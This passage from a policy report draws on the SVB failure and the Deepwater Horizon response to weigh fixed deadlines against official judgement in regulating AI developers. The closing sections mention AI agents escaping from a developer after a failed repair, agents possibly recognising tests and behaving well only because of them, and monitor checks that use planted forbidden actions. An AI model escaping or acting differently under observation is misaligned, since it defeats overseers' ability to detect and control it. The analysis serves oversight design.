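### Silicon Valley Bank: healthy capital and a run

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) never reached the first mandatory trigger. The Californian bank served technology companies, and its parent tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. Most deposits were above the insurance limit, so their owners had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

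On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California closed the bank on 10 March, too soon for a 90-day deadline to matter.

The capital figures did not show that the bank was at risk. At the end of 2022 the parent's main risk-based capital ratio was 12.1%, well above the minimum, as the Federal Reserve reports. The parent could leave out losses on bonds that it might sell. Counting those would have cut the ratio to 10.4%, which is still comfortably high, but even that figure leaves out losses on bonds the bank planned to keep until they matured. Supervisors had a better measure, which was unrealised losses relative to capital. In June 2022 an internal report listed SVB's parent among the banks where these were highest, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

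A different threshold would have drawn attention to SVB earlier. Under the rules in force before Congress and the Federal Reserve relaxed them in 2018 and 2019, a bank like SVB would have needed enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve calculated that SVB would have had 99.3% of the required amount in March 2022 and 73.2% in September.

But SVB might have managed its money differently under that rule. Making up the December shortfall of about $8 billion would have covered only a fifth of one day's withdrawals, so the ratio would have been more useful as a reason to investigate than as protection against the run. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* notes that the Federal Reserve blamed the looser rules instead of inflation and its own interest-rate rises.

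### Thirty-one open findings

Supervisors had found many of SVB's weaknesses. When they find a problem, they issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must correct within a reasonable time, or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is more urgent. A May 2022 letter to SVB's parent, later released by the Federal Reserve (2023), says that examiners "may" move an unresolved matter into the urgent category but sets no date by which they must do so.

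SVB and its parent had 31 such findings open when the bank failed, 12 of them urgent, and the oldest dated from June 2019. Several concerned the weaknesses that brought the bank down:

| Date | What supervisors did | Days before the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Opened six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors on demand | 493 |
| 31 May 2022 | Opened urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 283 |
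| 17 August 2022 | Rated the parent's governance deficient | 205 |
| 15 November 2022 | Opened a finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk | 115 |
| 1 December 2022 | Warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | 99 |

Supervisors should have downgraded SVB before August 2022. A new team took over the bank's supervision in 2021 because it had passed $100 billion in assets. That autumn, the team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but waited because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier and officials thought they needed more evidence. SVB therefore kept its satisfactory rating for most of a year.

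A deficient rating normally leads to an informal enforcement agreement. Federal and California officials began drafting one in August 2022. Several offices had to review it, and some officials wondered whether to include the results of upcoming examinations. The agreement was still a draft when the bank failed, 205 days after the rating.

Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, although no formal policy required this. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement on its computer systems, but dropped the plan without asking for approval because they believed senior policymakers would not support it.

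The supervisors also lacked people and experience. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of American banks grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3%. SVB's earlier examiners generally came from a group that worked with smaller banks. The new team had to learn how the bank worked while its condition was getting worse.

The Federal Reserve's review (2023) blames SVB's managers and directors first, but also states that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a bank-industry witness said more specifically that supervisors had neither ranked their findings nor focused them on the risks that caused the bank to fail. The findings partly support him, since only seven of the 31 concerned liquidity or interest rates, while many dealt with matters such as computer access and data protection.

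This weakens the case for a simple deadline. Suppose every finding still open after 180 days had gone automatically to a senior official, who had to order a fix or record a reason for waiting. The six liquidity findings would have reached her on 1 May 2022, ten months before the run. But by the time SVB failed, she would have received 21 findings from this bank alone, and the one on interest-rate modelling would not have been among them. Such a rule would work better if examiners first marked the few findings about problems that could bring down the bank.

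### Objections to adding more triggers

After the 2008 crisis, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on unsafe practices as well as capital. Of the 29 specialists it surveyed, 23 wanted to change the system. CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011) records that the regulators' joint council told Congress about possible reforms in December 2011. When SVB failed, the mandatory triggers were still based on capital.

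False alarms are one reason for caution. Suppose 160 of 8,000 banks will fail within a year, and a new trigger catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the healthy ones. It would flag 128 failing banks and 392 healthy ones, so about three out of four alarms would be wrong. Even GAO's own statistical model gave uncertain early signals. At the start of 2008, it gave the banks that later failed without setting off the capital triggers an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. It would be hard to justify closing a bank that will probably survive, but an early trigger could instead require an inspection or a pause in growth.

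Runs are a more serious problem. If uninsured depositors learn that a bank has crossed a threshold, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure the rule was meant to prevent. Kupiec sees it as an advantage that depositors could follow his ratio themselves, but SVB's depositors showed how fast they can react to bad news. Supervisors could keep an early trigger confidential, but outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether the supervisors had obeyed it. Investors may also avoid a bank near the closure threshold because closure would wipe out their money.

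Some risks are also hard to quantify. In the 1990s, regulators tried to adjust capital requirements for banks that lent too much to one industry, but they could not find a reliable measure and left the matter to examiners' judgement.

### What has changed since SVB failed

In 2024 GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve give its examiners clearer and more specific procedures for escalating problems, and it again asked Congress to consider triggers that do not depend on capital.

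Tarullo doubts that better procedures will be enough. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so the rules use substitutes such as capital. Supervisors have to use judgement to notice when a bank meets the rules but is still dangerous. Their superiors cannot easily check that judgement, and procedures introduced to control it may discourage supervisors from using it. He therefore expects serious failures from time to time, even under leaders who want strong supervision. The problems at SVB and two other banks that failed that spring built up under appointees of both parties, which fits his argument, although he cautions against generalising from three cases.

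Supervision has since become lighter. Tarullo cites October 2025 reports that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%, and May 2026 reports that President Trump's appointees were relaxing supervision in other ways. With fewer examiners, more depends on the fixed capital triggers, which SVB never set off.

### How a receiver learns to run a bank

American authorities regularly close banks, and they do it by taking them over. The FDIC doesn't need to know every bank in advance, because banks do similar work and other banks can usually buy a failed one. When one fails, the FDIC still has to learn which deposits are insured, what the loans are worth and which computer systems must keep running.

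The 90-day rule gives the FDIC time to prepare for a bank's failure. FDIC officials told GAO that advance notice lets the agency and possible buyers inspect a failing bank's assets and debts, and that this leads to higher bids. A supervisor that delays the warning therefore delays the FDIC's preparation as receiver.

Large banks must also give the FDIC a plan for their own failure. SVB submitted its first plan on 1 December 2022, 99 days before it failed. The plan described the bank as it was at the end of 2021, but clients had withdrawn tens of billions of dollars since then. Under the rules before 2018, SVB's parent would also have had to file a plan, starting in July 2019.

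Much of the remaining knowledge comes from the bank's existing staff. After SVB failed, the FDIC offered the bank's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their salary. It moved the business into a temporary "bridge bank" under a new chief executive and, on 26 March, agreed to sell most of it to First Citizens, another American bank. Ordinary staff could keep payments moving while the FDIC replaced the people at the top. A regulator can also have a healthy bank rehearse a sale and time how long staff take to assemble the records a buyer would need.

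An authority that took control of an AI developer could copy some of this by using containment plans like those California has proposed and paying the engineers to stay. But it would have no equivalent of the FDIC's staff, who have closed hundreds of banks, and the few companies able to run the most capable models would be the developer's direct competitors.

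## The Deepwater Horizon well in 2010: a government that could not run what it commanded

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil escaped into the sea for 87 days. Federal officials could legally direct the response from the start, but they had no equivalent of the FDIC's staff. The top of the well was about 5,000 feet (1,500 m) under water, and officials had to rely on BP, the company that had lost control of the well, to stop the leak.

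The most detailed account is *Stopping the Spill*, a November 2010 paper by the staff of the presidential Oil Spill Commission, who called it preliminary. It relies partly on confidential interviews, so many of the officials and engineers it cites are unnamed, and they were judging their own work.

### Why the government kept BP

Congress had set the legal roles in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill. The company that spills the oil is the "responsible party", which pays for the response and supplies equipment. A Coast Guard officer directs the company and can issue orders with the force of law. For this spill, the government also appointed Admiral Thad Allen as national incident commander. According to his report to the National Response Team, he was the first person to hold that role. The House Oversight Committee (2012) describes the main alternative as putting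 the response under federal control through the Stafford Act, the general disaster relief law.

On 23 May, a month into the leak, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar threatened to push BP "out of the way" if it did not do its job. The White House had said a week earlier that a federal takeover was impossible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010). On 24 May, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Robert Gibbs, Admiral Thad Allen* (2010), Allen called Salazar's threat "more of a metaphor" and said that pushing BP aside would raise the question "to replace them with what?"

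The well was too deep for divers, so the work required robot submarines, specialised ships and people who had used both on oil wells. Private companies owned the equipment and employed the people. Allen said in PBS's *Coast Guard's Allen Outlines Roles of BP, Government in Gulf Oil Cleanup* that he had asked the heads of other oil companies whether BP's plans differed from what they would do. He described many of BP's steps as standard for a well on dry land.

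The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, had at most five people overseeing BP's work in Houston. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. Another thought the industry had ten times the agency's expertise. When senior Interior officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company. So a takeover would have replaced BP with a competitor that first had to learn about the well.

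### From watching to refusing

Federal officials gained control over BP's decisions in stages:

| Date in 2010 | What changed |
|---|---|
| Late April | MMS staff watched BP's first attempts to close the well and did not have to approve them |
| Late April to May | MMS and the Coast Guard checked BP's written procedures for safety hazards and approved them |
| Early May to 12 May | Scientists from three national laboratories arrived, and Energy Secretary Steven Chu formed a team of scientific advisers |
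| 28 May | Officials insisted on attending BP's closed meetings |
| 19 June | The Coast Guard required BP to submit every containment decision for review |
| 8 July | Allen required his own approval for key steps |
| 13 July | Allen postponed a test about two hours before it was due to start |

The early approvals gave little protection against a bad plan. On 6 May, BP began lowering a 98-ton steel dome to collect oil from the larger leak. It told Interior Department leaders that the chance of success was "Medium/High". Other industry experts expected the dome to fail because gas from the well would form icy crystals in the cold seawater. The crystals did form, clogging the dome and making it float upwards before engineers regained control. Federal officials had checked the procedure for hazards but had not examined BP's plan for dealing with the crystals or its estimate of success.

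Salazar had more effect when he insisted that BP drill a second relief well as a backup to the one it was preparing to drill, an order that took little technical knowledge to give. A relief well is a separate hole that meets the damaged well deep underground and lets engineers seal it. This was the most reliable remedy but would take about three months. BP started drilling the second well on 17 May.

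Chu is a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, but he and most of his advisers had to learn deepwater engineering as they went. The laboratory scientists worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters and the MMS staff on the third. One MMS employee who stayed until early July never dealt with the scientists. BP answered questions but volunteered little, so officials had to know what to ask for. METR and Redwood had a similar problem at OpenAI.

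BP's next attempt to stop the leak failed after it went ahead without an accurate measurement of the flow. From 26 to 28 May, it tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, recalled that modelling had shown this was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels of oil a day were flowing out. The government's official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day, but it later put the flow in early May at around 60,000.

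BP attributed the top kill's failure to broken pressure-relief disks in the well's steel lining, which could have let the mud escape into the rock. If the disks had broken, capping the well could force oil out the same way. The laboratory scientists doubted that much mud had escaped through the disks, but they could not dismiss BP's theory, so both sides set aside capping the well and concentrated on collecting the oil. Several government scientists later concluded that the oil had probably been flowing too fast for the mud to stop it. BP closed a cap on the well 48 days after the last top kill attempt. Capping the well earlier might not have been safe, but a good estimate of the flow would have helped officials challenge BP's diagnosis.

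On the night of 28 May, more than five weeks after the blowout, MMS regional director Lars Herbst and Coast Guard Admiral Kevin Cook walked into one of BP's meetings about the failure and said they had a right to be there. BP's staff were surprised, because officials had apparently not insisted before.

### Did the oversight help?

After the top kill, Chu's advisers made BP plan for worst cases before it acted. One senior official described BP's earlier attitude as "hope for the best, plan for the best, expect the best". Tooms complained that theoretical scientists think about risk differently from engineers and that the advisers had slowed the work. The government's team did not trust BP's judgement of risk because BP's well had just blown out.

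The laboratory scientists in Houston saw some truth in both views. They valued the advisers' questions about BP's plans but spent time disproving some of the advisers' ideas. In June, the advisers wanted pressure readings from a loosely fitting cap that was collecting oil. BP installed a gauge, and reading it kept a robot submarine occupied. When lightning stopped collection for over an hour on 15 June, the pressure should have risen sharply, but the gauge barely moved. It was probably broken, and scientists at three national laboratories had been studying its readings.

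Other suggestions were much more useful. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, proposed on 12 May that BP draw oil out through pipes on the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of the well. From 16 June, a ship drew oil through one of these pipes and burned up to 10,000 barrels a day. Officials also made BP put two pressure sensors in the tight cap it was building. These were accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch, compared with 400 for the old sensor on the blowout preventer.

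From mid-June, officials increasingly consulted BP's competitors, often in conference calls with thirty or more people. One industry participant said the calls had no agenda, he rarely saw confidential data, and companies worried about legal liability. BP thought its competitors had a conflict of interest, and some officials discounted their advice for this reason. In late July, an executive whose firm owned one of BP's contractors warned BP in writing against its next step. Tooms recalled the executive saying privately that he only wanted to protect his firm from liability, but the commission's staff could not confirm this.

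Once officials knew enough to challenge BP, their oversight seems to have been worth the delays it caused. The clearest delays postponed the installation of the tight cap by a few days and its testing by one day. More oil leaked into the sea as a result, but closing the cap could have made the disaster much worse, and BP's forecasts had repeatedly been too optimistic.

### The well integrity test, hour by hour

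BP had bolted the new cap, called a capping stack, onto the blowout preventer by 12 July. Closing its valves would stop the leak but raise the pressure inside the well. If the well's steel lining was damaged, oil could escape into the surrounding rock and come up through the seabed, where it would be almost impossible to contain. The reservoir had held about 110 million barrels.

The Well Integrity Team, a group of government scientists, estimated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before oil reached the seabed. They expected the cracks to close again if BP reopened the cap quickly enough. For safety, the government set the limit on leakage at 20,000 barrels.

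Nobody could measure such a leak directly, so the test relied on pressure at the cap. An intact well should hold a high pressure, and a leaking one should lose some of it. Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well*, give the same pressure limits as the commission's staff:

| Pressure after closing the cap | What it suggested | How long the cap could stay closed |
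|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 psi | Serious damage to the well | BP must reopen it within 6 hours |
| 6,000 to 7,500 psi | Either a moderate leak or a reservoir with less pressure left than expected | 24 hours |
| Above 7,500 psi | Little risk of a leak | 48 hours, and perhaps longer |

If the well was losing 60,000 barrels a day and all of it went into the rock, 15,000 barrels would escape in six hours, the shortest period, which is below the government's limit.

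Allen authorised the test on 12 July. On 13 July, about two hours before it was due to begin, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen postponed the test for 24 hours while officials consulted more experts, who concluded by the next morning that the risks were manageable. BP then needed another day to repair a small leak in the cap. It closed the well at 2:25 p.m. on 15 July.

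The pressure rose to just over 6,600 psi and then climbed very slowly, which put it in the uncertain range. That afternoon, a member of the Well Integrity Team told Chu's advisers that his model implied a leak of about 3,500 barrels a day. Garwin wanted to stop the test immediately. After an hour and a half, the advisers agreed that the Coast Guard should order BP to reopen the well, and apparently nobody argued for keeping it closed. Hickman and colleagues, who belonged to the team, describe a slightly less urgent government plan to reopen the well after 24 hours unless further analysis showed that it was sound.

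BP wanted to keep the well closed and called Herbst, who had not attended the meeting. He looked at the data and agreed to leave it closed overnight. Admiral Cook then reminded the senior officials that both sides had planned for a reading like this and had agreed to allow 24 hours, and his argument prevailed. Even a leak of 3,500 barrels a day would have used less than a fifth of the 20,000-barrel allowance in that time. But several advisers feared that the monitoring might miss a leak.

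In Houston, Steve Hickman of the US Geological Survey photographed the pressure graph with his mobile phone and sent it to his colleague Paul Hsieh in California. BP had warned against sharing the results because they could affect its share price. Overnight, Hsieh adapted a computer program designed for groundwater to model the oil reservoir. He assumed that the well had no leak and had released 55,000 barrels a day for 86 days. He then simulated closing the cap, and the model produced a pressure close to the observed 6,600 psi.

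The reading therefore had a harmless explanation. The 7,500 psi figure was based on an incomplete picture of the reservoir's shape and an unreliable gauge on the old blowout preventer. Hsieh's result gave officials a reason to continue, although a leak could still have explained the pressure. BP presented its own analysis to the same effect on the morning of 16 July. Participants later disagreed about which presentation had been more influential.

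### Short extensions instead of a final decision

The government kept the well closed but reviewed the decision every six hours, then every 12 and later every 24. From 17 July, Allen formally extended the test a day at a time. BP and the government examined the pressure data and underwater surveys separately before discussing them. Ships made 28 seismic surveys of the rock after the closure, up to four a day, and robots monitored the seabed.

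Each extension gave officials another chance to reopen the well if the evidence changed. On 18 July, they learned of methane seeping from the seabed some distance from the well, but by the next day they had established that it was natural. On 22 July, as Tropical Storm Bonnie approached, Allen kept the well closed even though some monitoring ships had to leave. Meanwhile, Hsieh and his colleagues revised their model as new pressure readings came in, and its forecasts became more certain.

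Reopening the well had a downside too, since oil would have flowed into the sea for a time before ships could start collecting it again, a BP executive said in the Los Angeles Times' *Testing of capped oil well is extended* (2010). In early August BP pumped mud and cement into the closed well, under orders to stop if the pressure passed 8,000 psi. It finished sealing the well through the relief well on 19 September.

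The test combined pressure limits, a 24-hour period and expert judgement. The limits defined in advance which readings were clearly dangerous and which needed more thought. A single limit of 7,500 psi would have made BP reopen a sound well. The 24-hour period gave Hsieh a night to work and kept the advisers from reversing the decision within hours. It also meant that officials needed a reason to continue past the next afternoon. The government still needed people who understood reservoirs to explain the reading.

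The test was originally limited to 48 hours, but Allen kept renewing it for more than two weeks. Repeated renewals can turn into forbearance like that which kept weak banks open in the 1980s. This danger was smaller here because new data arrived before each decision and scientists outside BP analysed it.

### What an AI regulator could copy

A government stepping in at an AI developer would probably start where MMS did, able to give orders but dependent on the company's engineers and tools to carry them out. MMS and Coast Guard officials helped BP draft its procedures, so the procedures they approved were practical to follow. By contrast, Anthropic could not carry out the June 2026 order as written.

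The government depended on BP but still obtained an independent check. Hsieh used BP's figures for the reservoir, and a contractor hired by BP carried out the seismic surveys, but he built his own model and reached his own conclusion. An AI regulator could likewise have its own analysts examine a developer's raw logs, provided the analysts could read the logs and attend the engineers' meetings from the first day. The regulator could also consult competing developers, though this would raise the same worries about secrecy and self-interest that arose in Houston.

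Learning during the emergency would be too slow for many AI incidents. Officials needed more than five weeks to establish effective oversight of BP, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. In January 2011 the Oil Spill Commission concluded that neither industry nor government had prepared adequately for the risks of deepwater drilling. Its staff suggested requiring companies to plan for a blowout when they design a well and to build better instruments into blowout preventers. The equivalent for AI would be to install reliable logs and shutdown controls before a developer starts running agents.

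Short extensions could work well for restarting agents after a pause. Suppose a developer has suspended 2,000 agents and wants to restart them. A regulator could allow 50 to run for six hours without internet access. If an agent escaped, the test would end at once. If the logs showed something unexplained, the other agents would stay suspended while the company and outside analysts examined it separately. Permission would expire unless the regulator renewed it, so the agents would stop if nobody made a decision.

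But AI agents, unlike a well, might recognise a test and behave well because of it. The same physical laws governed the Macondo reservoir every day, so each new pressure reading made Hsieh's forecasts more reliable. Ten quiet days would therefore be weaker evidence about agents than about a well, especially if the agents' next task was different.

The scientists in Houston expected the rock to close again if BP acted in time. They could also estimate how much oil might leak before the damage became permanent, but nobody has a comparable estimate for an escaped agent.

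## Fixed deadlines and judgement compared, and what the intervener's knowledge changes

The table sets the cases side by side, including two American proposals that are not yet law.

| Case | What sets it off | Who decides | Who carries it out | Operating knowledge | Condition for restarting | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July 2026 tests | Staff judgement; since then, a 30-minute limit on severe alerts | OpenAI | OpenAI | High, but scattered among staff | OpenAI's own confidence | Tests resumed before managers knew of the earlier warnings |
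| US order against Anthropic | Officials' judgement | Commerce Secretary | Anthropic | Little sign of any before the order | Negotiated afterwards | Anthropic could not follow the order as written |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's judgement | European Commission | The provider | Can come from appointed experts | Not set in advance | Officials have no deadline to act |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident on a statutory list | Department of Homeland Security | The company | Little to give an order, much to verify it | None stated | Untried; excludes testing, where the July attack began |
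| California's proposal | Judgement of an imminent catastrophe or loss of control | State officials | The developer | Can come from independent testers | The imminent danger has passed | Untried |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing fixed | The developer | The developer | Grows with time on site | None | The developer may ignore findings |
| Reactor repair times | A set time after a safety system fails | The NRC, in advance | The plant's operators | Written into the licence | The equipment works again | Nobody identified the leak at Davis-Besse, so the clock never started |
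| Bank capital rule | A capital ratio, then up to 90 days | The bank's supervisor, within narrow limits | A receiver, normally the FDIC | Built up over hundreds of closures | Usually none, because another bank buys the business | Capital fell too late to give warning |
| Bank examiners' findings | Judgement | The bank's supervisors | The bank | Lagged behind SVB's growth | The bank corrects the fault | 31 findings were open when SVB failed |
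| Macondo well | Judgement, with pressure limits and short review periods for the final test | Federal incident commander | BP | Learned over five weeks | Fresh approval each day to keep the well closed | Officials approved early plans that they could not assess |

In every row except the bank capital rule, the operator carries out the decision. An outsider's ignorance therefore matters less for carrying out a stop than for deciding on one and checking the result.

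Judgement mostly failed because people waited. The NRC never sent its order to Davis-Besse, and SVB's enforcement agreement was still a draft after 205 days. But in the order against Anthropic, officials acted within about a day and chose a poorly suited restriction. Fixed triggers failed mainly by not going off or going off too late.

None of these cases includes a fixed trigger that forced a disastrous stop. This is only weak evidence for fixed triggers, because most of them became well known after somebody missed a danger. A needless shutdown that costs a company a few days' income rarely leads to a public inquiry.

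Whatever the trigger, the cases also differ in other ways, such as how much time officials have to learn and whether anyone knows how to stop safely. AI agents may also respond to the rule itself, unlike a reactor or an oil well.

### The theory of rules and discretion

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A ban on "excessive speed" is a standard, because a court decides what it requires later, when applying it to a particular driver. Writing a rule takes more work because someone has to study the problem first, but a standard is harder to use because drivers must guess what it requires and courts must work it out case by case. Rules therefore save work overall when similar situations come up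 often.

Monitoring outages at AI developers probably recur and resemble one another, so a regulator could study them once and set a repair time. The jailbreak of Fable 5 was harder to specify in advance. Kaplow also points out that rules can be complex. The nuclear formula for repair times is complicated, but engineers know how it works before anything breaks.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott give another reason for rules. Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and announces that it will not build flood defences there. People who expect it to give in will build houses anyway, and protecting those houses may then be the best policy. A wise and well-informed government that makes the best choice each time can therefore end up worse off than one that binds itself to a rule.

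Similarly, a developer that expects an extension has less reason to pay for a spare monitoring system. If its only system then fails while customers depend on the agents, granting the extension may be sensible. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when officials depart from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. However, an official must then sometimes enforce a stop that she can see is pointless.

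The threat of a stronger measure also affects how companies respond to milder ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a warning has little force if the company knows no order will follow. They give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank and had used many of them, but never the strongest.

Officials may also have selfish reasons to wait. *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (Boot and Thakor, 1993) models a regulator who wants a reputation for good monitoring. Closing a bank suggests she monitored it badly, so she closes it later than would be best for society. SVB's supervisors were slow to downgrade the bank after their colleagues had recently rated it satisfactory. That resembles the model, but the supervisors also believed they needed more evidence.

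Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A superior who knows too little to choose between proposals will tend to accept a better-informed subordinate's recommendation if their interests are similar enough. Federal officials had formal authority over BP from the start of the oil spill, but BP had most of the real authority until the officials learned enough to challenge it.

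In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates also put less effort into gathering information if they expect their superior to overrule them. An official who often overrides a developer's safety staff might therefore learn less from them.

A deadline gives an uninformed official some real authority, because she doesn't need the company's advice to know that the time has run out. She may still need that advice to know whether a repair works. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that rules move discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger, rather than removing it. If the company does all three, it still controls the outcome.

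### A worked example with assumed numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the best choice depends on what an official knows. They are not estimates of the costs at any real company.

- A developer's monitoring fails, and there is a 20% chance that the lapse hides a danger, such as agents breaking into another company.
- A danger costs 10 a day until somebody stops the agents. If nobody acts sooner, the developer finds and stops it on day 10.
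- Stopping the agents costs 6, whether or not there was any danger.
- Engineers repair half of the harmless lapses by day 3, but none of the dangerous ones.

If everyone waits, a dangerous lapse causes a loss of 106, with 100 from damage and 6 from the stop. One lapse in five is dangerous, so the average loss from waiting is 21.2 per lapse.

A fixed deadline on day 3 limits the damage from a dangerous lapse to 30, for a total of 36 with the stop. It also stops the agents in the half of harmless cases that engineers have not yet repaired. The average cost is:

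*0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 9.6*

Suppose instead that an official decides on day 1 whether to stop the agents. Let *q* be the probability that she is right, and assume that it is the same for dangerous and harmless lapses. A danger costs 16 if she recognises it and 106 if she misses it, while a needless stop costs 6. The average is:

*0.2 × [16q + 106(1 − q)] + 0.8 × 6(1 − q) = 26 − 22.8q*

Her judgement is cheaper than the deadline if *q* is above about 0.72.

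She could also decide on day 1 with the deadline as a backstop. The agents then stop on day 3 if the lapse is still open, even if she has decided to wait. A danger that she misses now costs 36 instead of 106, but the backstop also stops half of the harmless cases that she correctly left alone. The average becomes:

*0.2 × [16q + 36(1 − q)] + 0.8 × [3q + 6(1 − q)] = 12 − 6.4q*

| How often the official is right | Deadline alone | Judgement alone | Judgement with backstop |
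|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.6 | 19.2 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 9.6 | 14.6 | 8.8 |
| 70% | 9.6 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Judgement with a backstop has the lowest expected loss of the three when *q* is between about 0.38 and 0.85. Even an official who is right only half the time improves on the deadline alone, because catching a danger two days earlier reduces the loss by 20, while a needless early stop adds only 3 on average. Above 0.85, the official misses so few dangers that the backstop mainly stops harmless cases she has already cleared.

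An official can also be right most of the time and still handle dangerous lapses badly. Suppose she judges 90% of harmless lapses correctly but, because she is reluctant to act, stops only half of the dangerous ones. She is right in 82% of all cases, yet her judgement alone leads to a loss of 12.7, more than the deadline does. Adding the backstop reduces the loss to 7.8. A backstop is therefore especially useful when an official is reluctant to act.

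People can be very reluctant to intervene even when the danger is plain and intervening is easy. Perez recounts how a man fell on an escalator at a Boston-area station in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

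### How drastic an automatic act should be

Stopping an AI system may cost much more than 6. If it costs *s*, the average total cost is 6 + 0.6*s* with the day-3 deadline and 20 + 0.2*s* with waiting, so the deadline is worse than waiting when *s* is more than 35.

| Policy | Stop costs 6 | Stop costs 20 | Stop costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop as soon as monitoring fails | 6.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Stop on day 3 unless repaired | 9.6 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
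| Wait | 21.2 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| Judgement on day 1, right 50% of the time | 14.6 | 23.0 | 41.0 |
| Judgement on day 1, right 90% of the time | 5.5 | 9.4 | 17.8 |

With these numbers, if a stop causes a loss of less than 15, stopping immediately leads to a smaller overall loss than a three-day deadline. This supports very short limits for mild measures, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alert or pausing the activity. If the loss from a stop is between 15 and 35, the three-day deadline is better than either stopping immediately or waiting.

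An official's knowledge matters more when the measure is more drastic. Raising the official's accuracy from 50% to 90% reduces harm by about 9 units per lapse if a stop itself does 6 units of harm, and by about 23 if it does 50. If a stop does 50 units of harm, an official who is right only half the time does more harm than good, and so does the fixed deadline.

An intervener that doesn't understand a system should therefore act at a fixed deadline, but the automatic action should be mild. When the deadline passes, the rule could require the developer to admit an outside expert, cut the agents' internet access or pause the few agents that the failed monitor was watching. Somebody who can judge the case should normally decide whether to suspend a whole model. A takeover requires even more knowledge, so a missed deadline is a poor reason for one.

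Deadlines in nuclear and banking law can end in shutting down a reactor or closing a bank, but people in both industries acquired the necessary knowledge beforehand, through the safety analysis behind each reactor's licence and the FDIC's long experience of closing banks. An AI regulator could attach stronger measures to its deadlines once it had comparable preparation.

The limit of 35 also depends on how bad the danger could be. If an undetected danger cost 100 a day instead of 10, an automatic stop would be better than waiting as long as the stop cost less than 350. Someone who believes that escaped agents could cause a catastrophe can therefore reasonably support much harsher automatic measures than someone who expects data breaches. Nobody has reliable figures for either the damage or its probability.

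The harm caused by the stop may be just as uncertain. A developer might expect pausing a model to do little harm, even though a hospital relies on it to sort urgent messages. If officials estimate the harm of a pause at 6 and the actual figure is 50, the day-3 deadline makes matters worse on average.

### Late clocks and false repairs

The example so far assumes that everyone knows when the monitoring failed. Each day that the countdown to the deadline starts late adds an average of 2 in damage, because one lapse in five causes damage of 10 a day. If engineers make no further repairs in the meantime, a delay of about six days removes the deadline's whole advantage over waiting.

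Most AI reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers or becomes aware of an incident, which gives developers little reason to look hard for problems. A regulator could instead count the repair deadline from the last time the monitor was shown to work. For example, an evaluator could plant a harmless but forbidden action every hour and check that the monitor flags it. If a test failed or its result did not arrive, the deadline would run from the last successful test. The developer would then gain no extra time by failing to notice the fault.

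Rosenbacke and colleagues propose safeguards against gaming their two published clocks, and these would suit repair deadlines too. A supervisor would keep the raw logs and timestamps, check a sample of decisions and publish any change to the counting rules. This takes staff and access, so even a simple deadline requires some expertise to police.

A developer can also meet a deadline with a repair that doesn't work. In July, OpenAI fixed its compromised server within two days, which would have satisfied a 72-hour rule, but the agents escaped again. In the example, if developers meet the day-3 deadline with a failed repair in one in three dangerous lapses, the average loss rises from 9.6 to about 14.3.

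Officials can reduce this problem by writing the test of a successful repair before anything fails. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical trials, in which researchers state in advance what will count as success so that they cannot adjust the standard to fit the result. A test for agents that have already escaped once is still hard to specify, because it has to cover new escape routes as well as the one they used.

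A developer has more reason to start the clock late or to call a doubtful repair finished if the penalty it expects is losing its main product for a week rather than a visit from an expert.

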